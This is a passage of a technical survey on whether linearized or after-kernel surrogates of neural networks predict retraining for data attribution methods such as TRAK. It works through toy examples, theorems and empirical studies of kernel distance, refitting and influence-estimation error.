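If training is lazy on both the full dataset and the subset of interest, the network retrained on the subset is close to the linearization around θ₀ refitted on that subset. The gradient features are nearly the same at θ₀ and θ*, so the initial tangent kernel and the after kernel are nearly equal, and the surrogate around θ* is almost the same linear model as the linearization around θ₀. Refitting the surrogate on the subset, starting from θ₀, therefore predicts the retrained network.

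For squared loss, Lee and colleagues' solution gives the prediction without any training. If the linearized network trains to convergence, its output is

f(x) = f₀(x) + K(x, X) K(X, X)⁻¹ (y − f₀(X))

where X is the set of training inputs, f₀ is the output at the starting weights and K is the kernel. Deleting an example means deleting its entries from X and y and solving again. The starting outputs appear twice, so a refit that ignores them predicts a different function unless they are close to zero.

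The after kernel is unnecessary in this regime, though, because the initial tangent kernel would do about as well. The choice of kernel matters only when features change, and in that case these theorems no longer show that the surrogate predicts retraining.

### A worked example with two features

A model with two weights can be lazy or not, depending on one number, α. Its output on an input with two coordinates is

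f(x) = (u₁² − α²)x₁ + (u₂² − α²)x₂

and both weights start at α, so the output starts at zero. The model is linear in x but not in its weights. Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2020), in *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models*, studied a close relative that subtracts the square of another trained weight where this model subtracts α².

Suppose we train the model with squared loss and gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Example A has input (1, 0) and label 1, and example B has input (1, 2) and label 1. The model's coefficients are β₁ = u₁² − α² and β₂ = u₂² − α². Fitting A requires β₁ = 1, and fitting B as well requires β₂ = 0. The final weights are therefore u₁ = √(1 + α²) and u₂ = α, and the output at the test input (1, 0) is 1.

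Now remove A and retrain. B requires only that β₁ + 2β₂ = 1, which has infinitely many solutions, so the path of training decides which one the model reaches. B's second coordinate is twice its first, so log u₂ always grows twice as fast as log u₁, and u₂/α = (u₁/α)² throughout. Setting q = (u₁/α)² turns B's condition into

2q² + q − 3 = 1/α²

and the output at (1, 0) is β₁ = α²(q − 1). For α = 10, q is 1.001998 and the output is 0.1998, so removing A changes it by −0.800. For α = 0.01, q is 70.47 and the output is 0.0069, a change of −0.993.

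To get the surrogate's answer, take the gradient features at the final weights, (2u₁x₁, 2u₂x₂), and refit on B alone, starting from an output of zero and choosing the smallest weights that fit. The refitted output at (1, 0) is the kernel value between (1, 0) and B divided by the kernel value of B with itself:

(1 + α²)/(1 + 5α²)

For α = 10 this is 101/501 = 0.2016, a change of −0.798, which is very close to the true change. For α = 0.01 it is 0.9996, so the surrogate predicts almost no change, although the output falls nearly to zero.

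The criterion separates the two cases. For this model, κ is about 0.27/α². The table shows the change in the output at (1, 0) when A is removed, for four values of α.

| α | κ | Retrained network | After-kernel refit from zero | Initial-kernel refit from zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0027 | −0.800 | −0.798 | −0.800 |
| 1 | 0.27 | −0.814 | −0.667 | −0.800 |
| 0.1 | 27 | −0.941 | −0.038 | −0.800 |
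| 0.01 | 2,700 | −0.993 | −0.0004 | −0.800 |

At α = 0.01, training on both examples makes u₁ about a hundred times larger and leaves u₂ where it started. The after kernel therefore gives the first coordinate a weight of about 4 and the second a weight of 0.0004, so the refit uses almost only the first coordinate to fit B. The retrained network instead fits B mostly with the second coordinate. Without A to hold the second coefficient at zero, u₂ grows faster than u₁, and training ends with coefficients of about 0.007 and 0.497.

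The initial tangent kernel treats both coordinates equally and always predicts −0.8, so in this example it does better than the after kernel whenever the features change. That won't hold in general. Here, the features learned from A and B together are bad for B alone, partly because removing A deletes half the data.

Woodworth and colleagues explain that, among the coefficients that fit the data, lazy training finds those with the smallest sum of squares, here (0.2, 0.4), while training from very small weights finds those with the smallest sum of absolute values, here (0, 0.5). Minimizing the sum of absolute values tends to leave most coefficients at zero. When only r of the d input coordinates matter, training from very small weights needs on the order of r·log d examples to generalize well, while lazy training needs on the order of d.

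The agreement at α = 10 depends on squared loss. *Implicit Bias in Deep Linear Classification* (2020) explains that with logistic loss, models like this one eventually leave the lazy regime at any finite starting scale. A larger α only delays the change.

### Where the refit starts

The refits in the table start from an output of zero, as the network did. If we instead start from θ* and refit on B alone, the surrogate already outputs 1 on B, so its loss and gradient are zero and its parameters don't change. It therefore predicts no change at (1, 0) for any α.

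At α = 10, the kernel changes by at most 1% during training and the refit from zero is off by only 0.002, so changes in the features don't explain why a refit from θ* fails. It fails because B alone doesn't determine the output at (1, 0), so the surrogate keeps the value learned from A. That would be correct if we continued training from θ* on B alone, since the real network wouldn't move either, but retraining starts from θ₀, before any training on A.

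Predicting a retrained network takes both suitable features and a suitable starting point. If we refit the surrogate from the network's actual starting weights, it predicts −0.800 at α = 10, but only −0.001 at α = 0.01, where its features are still wrong.

Penalizing distance from θ₀ makes the refit's result independent of its starting point. The surrogate's loss then has a single minimum for each subset of the data, and gradient descent reaches it from either θ₀ or θ*. The penalty contains θ₀, so this version of the surrogate still requires the network's initial parameters.

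### Influence in very wide networks

In *Rethinking Influence Functions of Neural Networks in the Over-parameterized Regime*, Zhang and Zhang (2021) studied whether lazy training makes leave-one-out influence predictable. They trained only the hidden-layer weights of one-hidden-layer ReLU networks, using squared loss plus a penalty on distance from θ₀. They proved that kernel regression with the infinite-width initial tangent kernel predicts the effect of removing one training example to any desired accuracy, if the layer is wide enough and the starting weights are small enough. Small starting weights keep the network's initial output close to zero, where the kernel regression starts.

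They then removed training images one at a time and retrained. The tasks were to tell 7s from 9s and cars from planes, each with 5,000 training images. On the 40 most influential images for the car and plane task, the correlation between predicted and actual influence rose from 0.968 with 10,000 hidden units to 0.996 with 80,000, and the rank correlation rose from 0.858 to 0.961. The digit results were similar.

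This is good evidence that the linear model can predict retraining when a network is lazy. The experiments succeeded even far outside the theorem's range. With everything else fixed, the width the theorem requires grows with the eighth power of the number of examples, and 5,000 to the eighth power is about 4 × 10²⁹. But these networks are much wider and shallower than those people usually want to explain, and the penalty toward θ₀ isn't standard.

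Zhang and Zhang also showed that the usual influence-function formula can fail even in this favourable setting. The formula multiplies by the trained model's error on the removed example, but it should use the error of a model trained without that example. With a weak penalty, the model fits every training example almost perfectly, so the first error is close to zero while the second can be large.

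We linearize the two-weight model at θ₀ with α = 10 and add a penalty of ½λ‖θ − θ₀‖² with λ = 4. Removing A then changes the output at (1, 0) by −0.791, but the usual formula gives −0.010. Dividing that estimate by the denominator from the leave-one-out formula, which is 0.012 here, gives the exact change.

TRAK drops that denominator, which does little harm because the denominator is close to 1 after TRAK's random projection. With 50,000 examples and gradient features reduced to 4,000 entries, it averages 1 − 4,000/50,000 = 0.92. But the factor 1 − pᵢ still comes from the full network, which may have memorized the example. TRAK can therefore give a memorized example a score near zero even if the network would get it badly wrong after retraining without it.

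## Can a network that has learned features still be described by its after kernel?

Most networks that people want to explain learn features, so the theorems on lazy training don't cover them. A kernel machine built on the after kernel may still describe such a network. Theorists have found several sets of conditions under which it does, and experimenters have measured how closely it describes ordinary networks.

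The test is whether a sum over training examples, Σᵢ cᵢK(x, xᵢ), reproduces the network's outputs on new inputs without the expansion's baseline, f(x;θ*).

### Networks trained with weight decay

Suppose training minimizes the sum of the losses ℓᵢ plus a weight-decay penalty, ½λ‖θ‖². At a stationary point the gradients of the two parts cancel, so

θ* = Σᵢ cᵢgᵢ, with cᵢ = −ℓ′ᵢ/λ

where gᵢ and ℓ′ᵢ are again example i's gradient features and the derivative of its loss. The final weights are a weighted sum of the training examples' gradient features, however much those features changed during training. With squared loss, an example's coefficient is the error the network still makes on it, divided by λ. Taking the inner product of both sides with the gradient features g(x) of any input gives

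g(x)·θ* = Σᵢ cᵢK(x, xᵢ)

The right side is a kernel machine in the after kernel. The left side usually isn't the network's output, but for homogeneous networks it is a fixed multiple of it. A network is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its weights by a positive number k multiplies its output by k^L. ReLU networks with L layers and no bias terms have this property. Differentiating with respect to k at k = 1 gives Euler's identity, g(x)·θ = L·f(x;θ), and therefore

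f(x;θ*) = (1/L) Σᵢ cᵢK(x, xᵢ)

Refitting gives the same function. Suppose a linear model v·g(x), with no baseline, is fitted to the same data with the same loss and the penalty ½λL‖v‖². At v = θ*/L its outputs equal the network's, so the gradient of its objective is Σᵢ ℓ′ᵢgᵢ + λθ*, which is zero. If the loss is convex in the output, this v is the only minimum, so the refitted kernel machine agrees with the network on every input.

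The two-weight network f(x) = a·relu(bx) is homogeneous of order 2. When it is trained from positive weights with squared loss and λ = 1 on a single example with x = 1 and label 5, it ends at a = b = 2. Its output on that example is then 4, so the remaining error and the example's coefficient are both 1. The kernel value between a positive input x and the training input is 8x. Half of that is 4x, exactly the network's output at x.

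*Training Neural Networks as Learning Data-adaptive Kernels* (2019) uses a related argument for squared loss. It treats the trained network as a least-squares projection, the closest approximation to the target among the functions that the network's learned kernel can express.

The weight-decay result is exact, but it requires a true stationary point, the same penalty on every weight, and homogeneity. Bias terms, softmax attention, and residual connections all break homogeneity, the last because different paths through the network then multiply different numbers of weights. Antorán and colleagues showed that g(x)·θ* equals the output in networks with normalization layers and a linear last layer, but normalization layers also leave the penalized loss without a minimum.

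The identity can also hold for a network that performs badly. For example, it holds when all the weights are zero, because the network and the kernel machine then both output 0 everywhere.

### Classifiers trained without weight decay

Without weight decay, a homogeneous classifier that labels every training example correctly never reaches a stationary point, and its weights keep growing. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Lyu and Li, 2019) studied the direction in which the weights grow.

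Lyu and Li's result involves the margin, which for a binary classifier is the output on an example multiplied by the example's label, +1 or −1. A hard-margin support vector machine (SVM) is the linear classifier with the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. Lyu and Li proved that any direction the network's weights approach in the limit is, up to scale, the solution of a hard-margin SVM whose kernel uses the gradients at that limit. The limiting weights are then a weighted sum of gradient features, so the network is again a kernel machine by Euler's identity.

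In this limit, only examples with the smallest margin can have nonzero coefficients, so deleting any other example leaves the SVM unchanged. TRAK's factor 1 − pᵢ behaves similarly late in training. It shrinks roughly like exp(−margin), so the examples with the smallest margins come to dominate the scores as all the margins grow.

The theorem requires a homogeneous network, a loss with an exponential tail such as logistic loss or cross-entropy, and a training loss low enough to guarantee perfect training accuracy. For ReLU networks it covers only gradient flow, because the version for ordinary gradient descent assumes a smooth network. It also doesn't guarantee that the network reaches its largest possible margin. The SVM solution is optimal given the learned features, but other features might have allowed a larger margin.

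The greater practical problem is that training approaches the limit very slowly. The size of the weights grows only like (log t)^(1/L) with training time t. When Lyu and Li trained convolutional networks on the MNIST handwritten digits for 10,000 epochs (passes through the data), the margin, normalized for the size of the weights, reached about 0.00018 and was still rising. Raising the learning rate as the loss fell took it to about 0.0012, more than six times as high. People usually train for far fewer epochs, so the theorem gives a reason to try an SVM on the after kernel but doesn't guarantee that the SVM will match the trained network.

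### Kernels that take shape before the loss falls

A feature-learning network can also become a kernel machine if its kernel settles into its final shape before the loss has fallen much, and afterwards only grows in scale. Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021) called this silent alignment in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*.

Under gradient flow with squared loss, the output on any input x changes at a rate proportional to

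Σᵢ Kₜ(x, xᵢ)(yᵢ − f(xᵢ))

where Kₜ is the kernel at time t. If Kₜ is a fixed kernel K multiplied by a growing number, that number speeds up every output equally. The outputs then follow the same path as they would under K alone, at a different speed, and end at the same solution, K(x, X)K(X, X)⁻¹y. Whatever the kernel did earlier doesn't matter if the outputs were still close to zero.

A network that has learned features can be described by its after kernel only if its weights start small. In a homogeneous network with L layers whose weights start at scale σ, the initial output is of order σ^L, and the trained network differs from kernel regression with its after kernel by an error of the same order. Small starting weights also make the features change quickly relative to the loss, which is the opposite of lazy training.

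Atanasov and colleagues worked this out for a linear network with two layers, f(x) = aᵀWx, learning a linear target of strength s in the direction β. They assumed whitened inputs, which vary equally in every direction. The kernel aligns with β after a time of about 1/s, and the loss falls after about (1/s)·log(s/σ²). By then the kernel is proportional to

xᵀ(ββᵀ + I)x′

so it weights the direction of the target twice as heavily as any other direction. In a linear network with L layers, it weights that direction L times as heavily.

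The two phases separate slowly as σ shrinks. With s = 1, reducing σ from 0.1 to 0.001 only moves the second phase from a time of about 4.6 to 13.8, while alignment stays at about 1. As σ shrinks in deeper networks, alignment and learning slow down at the same rate, but alignment still came first in simulations.

The effect also appeared in nonlinear networks. Atanasov and colleagues trained a two-layer ReLU network on 1,000 whitened images of handwritten 0s and 1s. The kernel aligned with the labels at around time 50, before the loss and the kernel's scale began to change at around time 300. Kernel regression with the after kernel matched the trained network's predictions on test images, while regression with the initial tangent kernel did not. A wide residual network trained on 100 whitened photographs behaved similarly, and its predictions correlated strongly with those of regression with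 its after kernel.

Whitening is a serious restriction, because neighbouring pixels in ordinary photographs are highly correlated. Without whitening, a network learns some directions in the data before others, so its kernel keeps changing shape while the loss falls. When Atanasov and colleagues reduced the whitening of 1,000 photographs step by step, their ReLU network moved further from the after-kernel prediction, though the after kernel still predicted the network much better than the initial kernel did.

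### When the kernel settles in ordinary training

Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning versus kernel learning*, measured how kernels change in image classifiers under standard training, mainly ResNet20, a small residual network, on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs. To compare the kernels K and K′ at two moments in training, they computed all the kernel values between training examples and took the kernel distance

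S(K, K′) = 1 − ⟨K, K′⟩ / (‖K‖·‖K′‖)

where ⟨K, K′⟩ multiplies matching entries of the two tables and adds them up. The distance is zero when one table is a multiple of the other, so it ignores growth in scale. In the two-weight network from the first section, for example, training raised every kernel value between positive inputs by 60%, but the kernel distance is zero. The kernel velocity is the distance between kernels a short time apart, here 0.4 epochs, divided by that time.

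The velocity started high, fell within a few epochs, and then stayed low but nonzero. This happened even at a constant learning rate, so the usual practice of lowering the rate late in training doesn't explain the slowdown.

Fort and colleagues then trained the real network up to a chosen epoch, replaced it with its linearization around the weights at that point, and trained only the linear model from there. Switching after three or four epochs cut the error to a third or less of the error from linearizing at the start. Switching after 30 to 90 epochs, or 15% to 45% of the full 200, gave about the same error as training the real network throughout. Most of the useful feature learning was therefore over well before training ended.

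This is weaker evidence for the kernel alone than it may seem, because the linear model keeps the network's output at the switch as its baseline. The later the switch, the less the linear model has left to learn, and a switch at epoch 200 would match the fully trained network with no linear training. The researchers also stopped the linear training where its test error was lowest, which favours the linear model.

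A comparison with slow training avoids part of this problem. Fort and colleagues continued training the real network from the same switching points at a very low learning rate. The slowly trained network beat the linear model only when the switch came in the first few epochs. For later switches, the linearization described slow training well, but not training at the usual, higher rates.

*Training NTK to Generalize with KARE* (2025) gives a formula for the late phase of training. If the kernel stays nearly constant after epoch T, the network at any later time is the network at epoch T plus a kernel machine in the after kernel, with an error that depends on how much the kernel still changes. The paper also proposes replacing the original network with the kernel entirely, but the formula alone doesn't justify this because it doesn't explain the network at epoch T. Fort and colleagues also saw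 the kernel keep changing at a steady velocity, so small changes can add up over a long run.

They also found a limit on where the linearization works. They split a partly trained network into two copies and finished training each with the data in a different random order. If the split came after the first two or three epochs, the copies ended in the same basin, meaning that the error didn't rise along a straight line between their weights. Earlier splits led to different basins. A linearization around one set of weights roughly described the test error across a region containing both copies when they shared a basin, but not when they were in different basins. Networks trained from different random starts typically end in different basins.

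### Refitting the after kernel from scratch

Long removed both the baseline and the network's weights from the comparison. The experiments used three two-class problems: 3s versus 8s and 5s versus 6s in MNIST, and cats versus dogs in CIFAR-10. After 0, 1, 3, 10, 30, 100 and 200 epochs of training, Long extracted the network's kernel and used it to fit a hard-margin SVM to the network's training data. Most of the networks had about 100,000 parameters, and each result was an average over ten runs.

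A few epochs of training greatly improved the kernel for fully connected networks on the digits and a convolutional network on cats and dogs. For much of training, the SVM also had a clearly lower test error than the network that supplied its kernel, and the network caught up only near the end. Long interprets this as the network learning its kernel first and its classifier afterwards. For the convolutional networks on digits, the initial kernel was already good, which left much less room for improvement.

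Long also trained networks at different learning rates to the same low training loss. Higher rates generally produced after kernels with lower SVM test error, so two networks that fit their training data equally well can have after kernels of different quality. This result fits the theory that small steps keep a network close to its initial features.

On the 3s and 8s in the learning-rate experiment, the SVM on the network's after kernel had a lower test error than the network, even though the network had almost no training error. Long concluded that the network wasn't approximating this SVM. Lyu and Li's theorem concerns the limit of infinite training, so the result is consistent with it, but shows that a nearly perfect fit to the training data isn't enough to reach that limit.

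Much of the kernel's accuracy may come from the last layer. For a small transformer that learned modular arithmetic, *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) splits each weight matrix's contribution to the kernel into two factors, the similarity of the two inputs' activations just before the matrix and the similarity of the output's sensitivities to the activations just after it. For a linear last layer with one output, the sensitivity is constant, so the layer's contribution depends only on the similarity of the last hidden activations. In most cases, SVMs that Long fitted on those activations alone were nearly as accurate as SVMs on the full after kernel, although the two kernels were sometimes quite different.

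### Equal accuracy and equal outputs

Two models can have the same test accuracy and still compute different functions. If each is right on 93% of test images, they could make their mistakes on entirely different images and disagree on 14% of the test set. Even if they agree on every label, they may be confident about different images. For attribution, the surrogate must track the network's output on individual images, but test accuracy is an average over all of them.

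Engel, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, therefore compared outputs directly. For each network, they fitted a kernel machine to the same training set using cross-entropy, leaving out the network's baseline. Their main kernel, which they called the trace kernel, adds up the after kernel's values for the separate class outputs and rescales the total so that every input has a similarity of 1 with itself.

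They then used Kendall's τ to compare the probabilities that the two models assigned to the correct class of each test input. Kendall's τ is the share of input pairs that both models rank in the same order, minus the share they rank in opposite orders. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, τ ranged from 0.70 to 0.88, so the models agreed on the order of roughly 85% to 94% of pairs. It was 0.78 both for ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and for BERT-base, an early language transformer, on judging whether sentences are grammatical. The kernel machine's accuracy was within about 2.2 percentage points of the network's in every case.

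Results for different kernels on ResNet18 show how little accuracy reveals about the match in outputs:

| Kernel | Kendall's τ with the network | Accuracy minus the network's (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Trace kernel | 0.776 | −0.30 |
| Trace kernel, randomly projected | 0.737 | −0.20 |
| Trace kernel, not rescaled | 0.658 | −0.52 |
| Last hidden layer only | 0.630 | −0.20 |
| Gradient of the summed class outputs, projected | 0.407 | −0.30 |

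The first and last kernels gave equally accurate classifiers, but one tracked the network's outputs far better than the other. The unrescaled version is closer to the plain after kernel, but its τ on BERT was only about 0.5. Part of the good match therefore depends on rescaling, which does not come from the Taylor expansion.

The random projection results are more encouraging for TRAK, which shrinks its gradient features the same way. Projecting down to 10,240 entries lowered τ by 0.04 on ResNet18 and by 0.01 on BERT. It also cut the time to compute the ResNet18 kernel from 389 hours to about one.

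Kendall's τ, like the LDS, depends only on order, so a surrogate could get every probability wrong and still have a τ of 1. It also covers only the correct class, so Engel and colleagues separately measured how often the two models made the same mistakes. Which kernel is most faithful depends partly on the measure. On BERT, the last-layer kernel did best on shared mistakes, at 0.91 against 0.67 for the trace kernel, but its τ was much lower, at 0.52 against 0.81.

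A surrogate can also find the training data responsible for a prediction without matching the network closely. In another experiment, Engel and colleagues added a yellow square to a tenth of the training images and changed their labels to one target class, which taught the network to give that label to any image with a square. The trace kernel's τ was only 0.57 on test images with squares. But when they flagged each test image for which at least three of the five most similar training images, according to this kernel, had squares, they caught every altered image with almost no false alarms. Only 1.65% of the last-layer kernel's flags were correct. Thousands of training images shared a distinctive mark that made them easy to find, so this result doesn't show that the trace kernel can rank ordinary training examples.

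### Evidence from transformers

The experiments by Fort, Long, Engel and their colleagues date from 2020 to 2024, and the only transformer they tested was BERT-base, which is tiny by 2026 standards. The exact results for homogeneous networks don't cover transformers because of their attention, normalization and residual connections.

*Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracks a vision transformer's kernel values between ten training examples over 800 epochs. The kernel's distance from a fixed reference kernel fell sharply in the first 50 epochs and then stayed near zero, and the kernel values looked almost identical from epoch 219 onwards. The early, rapid change resembles that in ResNet20, but here the kernel's scale seems to have settled as well. However, ten examples are very few, and a stable kernel isn't enough to show that a kernel machine reproduces the network's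 outputs. The experiment didn't include refits like those by Long and by Engel and colleagues.

Attribution researchers still use the after kernel. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) used it to build a Gaussian process, a kernel method that also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions. They score a group of training examples by how much removing the group increases the uncertainty of the prediction on a chosen input. They take gradients at the trained weights because this ties the kernel to the representation the model uses. That is a good reason to prefer the after kernel to the initial one, but the scores still assume that the features would stay the same without the removed examples.

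### Moving away from the final weights

The full linearized surrogate, including its baseline, can differ greatly from the network away from θ*. Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020) encountered this problem in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization* while estimating the uncertainty of predictions. Their method draws many sets of weights from a Gaussian centered on θ*, with a width set by the surrogate's curvature, and averages the resulting predictions.

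The trained network was 80.9% accurate on CIFAR-10. Averaging the linearized predictions over the sampled weights gave 81.4%, while averaging the real network's predictions over weights from the same distribution gave only 21.7%. On Fashion-MNIST, the linearized average was 92.3% accurate and the real network's average was 84.4%. Using a narrower distribution, which keeps the samples closer to θ*, raised the accuracy of the real network's averaged predictions on CIFAR-10 to 80.8%.

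A one-dimensional example in the same paper shows how this can happen. The model is 5·tanh(wx + b), and fitting the data requires a positive slope w. Some of the sampled weights have a negative w, which reverses the real model's predictions. The linearization extrapolates linearly from the model's behaviour near θ* and still gives sensible predictions.

For uncertainty estimates, Immer and colleagues reasonably recommend predicting with the linearized model, since the distribution of weights came from it. But for attribution, a surrogate that remains accurate where the real network fails mispredicts that network. However, retraining moves the weights to places where the network fits its data, rather than at random, so the gap after retraining could be much smaller than these figures suggest.

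### Fitting other data with the same kernel

Long fitted each kernel machine to the same data that had trained the network, as did Engel and colleagues. The theoretical results also describe a network using the kernel obtained from its own training data. Attribution changes the data but keeps the kernel fixed, so even a surrogate that matches the original network exactly can fail to match a network retrained on the changed data.

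In the weight-decay example, refitting the after kernel with a penalty of λL = 2 reproduces the network's output of 4 at x = 1. If the training label changes from 5 to 10, the refit gives 8, but the retrained network ends at a = b = 3 and outputs 9. If the label changes to 0.5 instead, the refit gives 0.4, while the penalty pulls the retrained network's weights to zero.

The failure was much larger in the two-feature model from the previous section. At α = 0.01, the after kernel from training on A and B, refitted on B alone, gave 0.9996, while the retrained network gave 0.0069. The same refit with the retrained network's own after kernel gave 0.0035, a good match relative to labels of 1. An after kernel can describe the retrained network here, but computing that kernel requires retraining the network first.

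## How much error does linearization add when one training example is removed?

The failures at the end of the previous section came from large changes to the data, such as deleting half of it. Removing one example out of 50,000 moves the weights much less, so freezing the features should add less error. But the influence that the surrogate has to predict is also tiny, so the error should be measured relative to that influence.

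Tong and colleagues bounded the error of each approximation in TRAK. They compared the true leave-one-out influence with the influence in the refitted surrogate, then with the single Newton step that replaces refitting, and finally with the score after random projection.

### How large the true influence is

The theorems cover two extreme cases, one where the test point is the removed training example and one where it is independent of the whole training set. The labels come from a model of the same form as the trained one, with true weights β*. The length ‖β*‖ is large in a large model. For example, ‖β*‖² is roughly p in a linear model with p weights of ordinary size.

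With n training examples, an example's influence on itself is of order ‖β*‖²/n, and its influence on an independent test point is at most of order ‖β*‖/n, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

We can recover both orders from the leave-one-out formula. Under the paper's assumptions, each example's gradient features form a vector of length about 1, spread evenly over roughly ‖β*‖² directions. The n examples together give each direction a curvature of about n/‖β*‖², so H⁻¹ scales vectors by about ‖β*‖²/n. The larger order comes from a vector's inner product with itself, which is about 1. The smaller order comes from the inner product of two unrelated vectors, which is about 1/‖β*‖ in ‖β*‖² dimensions.

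If ‖β*‖ is 10 and n is 10,000, a training example's influence is about 0.01 on itself and about 0.001 on an unrelated test input. Many real pairs of training and test inputs fall in between. Tong and colleagues sketch an argument that if the two inputs have correlation α, the influence is about α times the example's influence on itself, until it falls to the level for unrelated inputs. With these numbers, it reaches that level at a correlation of about 0.1.

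### The error from linearization

In both cases, the bound on the linearization error has the same order as the influence. The bound alone doesn't show that the error is this large, because the proof essentially adds the size of the true influence to the size of the surrogate's estimate, and a nearly perfect surrogate would satisfy the same bound. Simulations do provide evidence that it is, since the error grew with p and shrank with n at about the same rates as the influence.

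The paper's positive result also uses a lower bound on the surrogate's estimate of an example's influence on itself. This estimate is at least of order ‖β*‖²/n, while the surrogate's estimates for independent test points are at most of order ‖β*‖/n. The surrogate can therefore separate the two groups even if every magnitude is wrong.

The main simulation used a three-class classifier with p = 100 features and d = 200 weights. Tong and colleagues picked 100 training examples and computed each one's influence on itself and on ten new test points. The table compares the weakest self-influences (their 5% quantile) with the strongest influences on test points (their 95% quantile). A ratio above 1 means that the two groups barely overlap.

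| How they computed the influence | Self-influence, 5% quantile | Influence on unrelated points, 95% quantile | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact retraining | 0.111 | 0.067 | 1.66 |
| Refitted surrogate | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Single Newton step | 0.180 | 0.121 | 1.49 |
| Projection to 150 dimensions | 0.135 | 0.096 | 1.42 |
| Projection to 100 dimensions | 0.081 | 0.073 | 1.11 |
| Projection to 50 dimensions | 0.042 | 0.047 | 0.89 |
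| Projection to 20 dimensions | 0.012 | 0.029 | 0.42 |

Linearization overestimated both of these quantiles, and the 95% quantile of self-influence, by a factor of 1.6 to 1.8. Only the smallest influences grew more, with their 5% quantile increasing by a factor of 2.7. Because most influences grew by similar factors, the ratio between the groups fell only from 1.66 to 1.49.

### Where the inflation comes from

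This inflation comes from TRAK's choice of output, the log-odds of the correct class. The simulated model is a linear classifier, so each class's score is a weighted sum of the features, and the output is the only source of nonlinearity. The log-odds equal the correct class's score minus the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the other scores. With two classes there is only one other score, so the output is linear in the weights and linearization adds no error. With three or more, the output curves downward as a function of the weights.

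The surrogate leaves out this curvature term. In this model, the term always adds to the curvature of the loss, so the surrogate underestimates the curvature and predicts too large a change in the weights.

Suppose a classifier has no input features and learns only how common each class is, from 100 examples of each of three classes. The log-odds of the first class are log(100/200), or −0.693. Removing one example of that class changes them to log(99/200), a drop of 0.010. The refitted surrogate predicts a drop of 0.020. With ten classes of 100 examples each, the true drop is still 0.010, but the surrogate predicts 0.094. In general, when a linear classifier gives K classes equal probability, the surrogate overstates small influences by a factor of about K − 1. The simulation's factors of 1.6 to 1.8 are close to the 2 expected for three classes.

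Linearizing the three class scores separately would remove the error, because the scores are already linear in the weights. The simulation therefore measures the error caused by TRAK's choice of output, and its model has no hidden layers whose features could change. The paper's other simulations, of binary classification and Poisson regression, used linear outputs and had no linearization error. None of these simulations measures the error from freezing a deep network's features.

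### The Newton step and the projection

The Newton step adds very little error because removing one of many examples moves the weights so little that the curvature of the loss hardly changes. Tong and colleagues proved that the error is smaller than the influence by a factor of about √n, and in their simulations it was smaller still. In the three-class experiment, the error changed the 5% quantile of self-influence by only about 0.1%. The four-example regression from the second section, where removing the only negative example sent the output to infinity, doesn't meet the theorem's conditions.

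Random projection can add much more error. TRAK compresses each example's d gradient features to k numbers. Self-influence behaves like the squared length of a vector projected onto a random k-dimensional subspace, which is on average k/d of the original squared length. Influence on an unrelated point behaves like an inner product with a vector whose length has been multiplied by √(k/d), so it falls more slowly as k decreases. In the simulation, halving k from 100 to 50 roughly halved self-influences but cut influences on unrelated points by only about a third.

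Projection therefore shrinks the gap between the groups to √(k/d) of its original size. To keep the groups separated, Tong and colleagues recommend a k much larger than d/‖β*‖². This threshold is only 2 in the simulation, yet the quantiles had already crossed at k = 50. The condition concerns typical sizes, and the tails of the two groups begin to overlap at a larger k.

TRAK also uses several networks, averaging the factor 1 − pᵢ and the similarity factor separately across them and then multiplying the averages. The result differs from the average score by the covariance of the two factors, and adding more networks doesn't remove this difference. If TRAK averaged complete scores instead, using M networks would help about as much as multiplying k by M. Setting small scores to zero can widen the gap between the groups again, but it doesn't restore the magnitudes.

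For a network with ten million parameters and a projection to 4,000 dimensions, the formulas predict that self-influences shrink 2,500-fold and influences between unrelated examples only 50-fold. They probably overstate the damage, because they assume similar curvature in all ten million directions, while the surrogate's loss is curved in at most one direction per training example. Engel and colleagues' results for projected kernels also suggest less damage.

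### Rankings on real photographs

Users of TRAK mostly want to know which training examples matter most for a new input. The theorems don't answer this, because they distinguish an example's influence on itself from its influence on unrelated points but don't rank the influences among unrelated points.

Tong and colleagues tested this order on CIFAR-10 with another linear classifier. They reduced each image to 200 random combinations of its pixels, which gave a ten-class model with 1,800 weights and a test accuracy of 39%. For each of 100 test images, they ranked 100 training images by influence.

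The refitted surrogate identified the correct most positive training image for 74 of the 100 test images. Its ten most positive images had a 77% overlap with the true ten, compared with 10% for a random choice. The Newton step did equally well. Projection to 1,350, 900 and 450 dimensions reduced correct first choices to 68, 44 and 26, and the top-ten overlap to 58%, 47% and 34%.

The surrogate was much worse at recovering exact order, and listed the five most positive images in the right order for only six test images. So even for a linear classifier, the scores are better for finding a set of important images than for ranking them precisely.

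### Why ordinary deep networks fall outside the theorems

The main theorems assume that the model has fewer parameters than training examples and that the surrogate loss has a single minimizer. The training loss must be strongly convex in the output, meaning that its second derivative stays above some positive number. The Hessians must also be well-conditioned, with curvature of similar size in every direction, throughout the region between the true weights, the trained weights and the leave-one-out weights.

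Modern networks usually have more parameters than examples, which rules out the required curvature. Logistic loss violates the convexity condition as a network's predictions become confident, because the loss's second derivative, p(1 − p), approaches zero.

The theorems wouldn't cover an ordinary ReLU network even with more data. In the two-weight network f(x) = a·relu(bx), the gradient features of x = 3 and x = 1 are the parallel vectors (3, 6) and (1, 2), and more positive inputs never add a second direction. Every hidden ReLU unit creates at least one flat direction in weight space, because multiplying its incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number leaves the output unchanged.

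Tong and colleagues offer a network with one hidden layer of h units as an example that meets their conditions when n is larger than d and much larger than h². But they check the condition on the tails of the gradient's distribution only for a linear activation, which makes the network a linear function of its p inputs. The gradient features then span at most p dimensions, fewer than the number of weights, so the curvature condition fails. The example therefore doesn't show that any network with a hidden layer meets all the conditions together.

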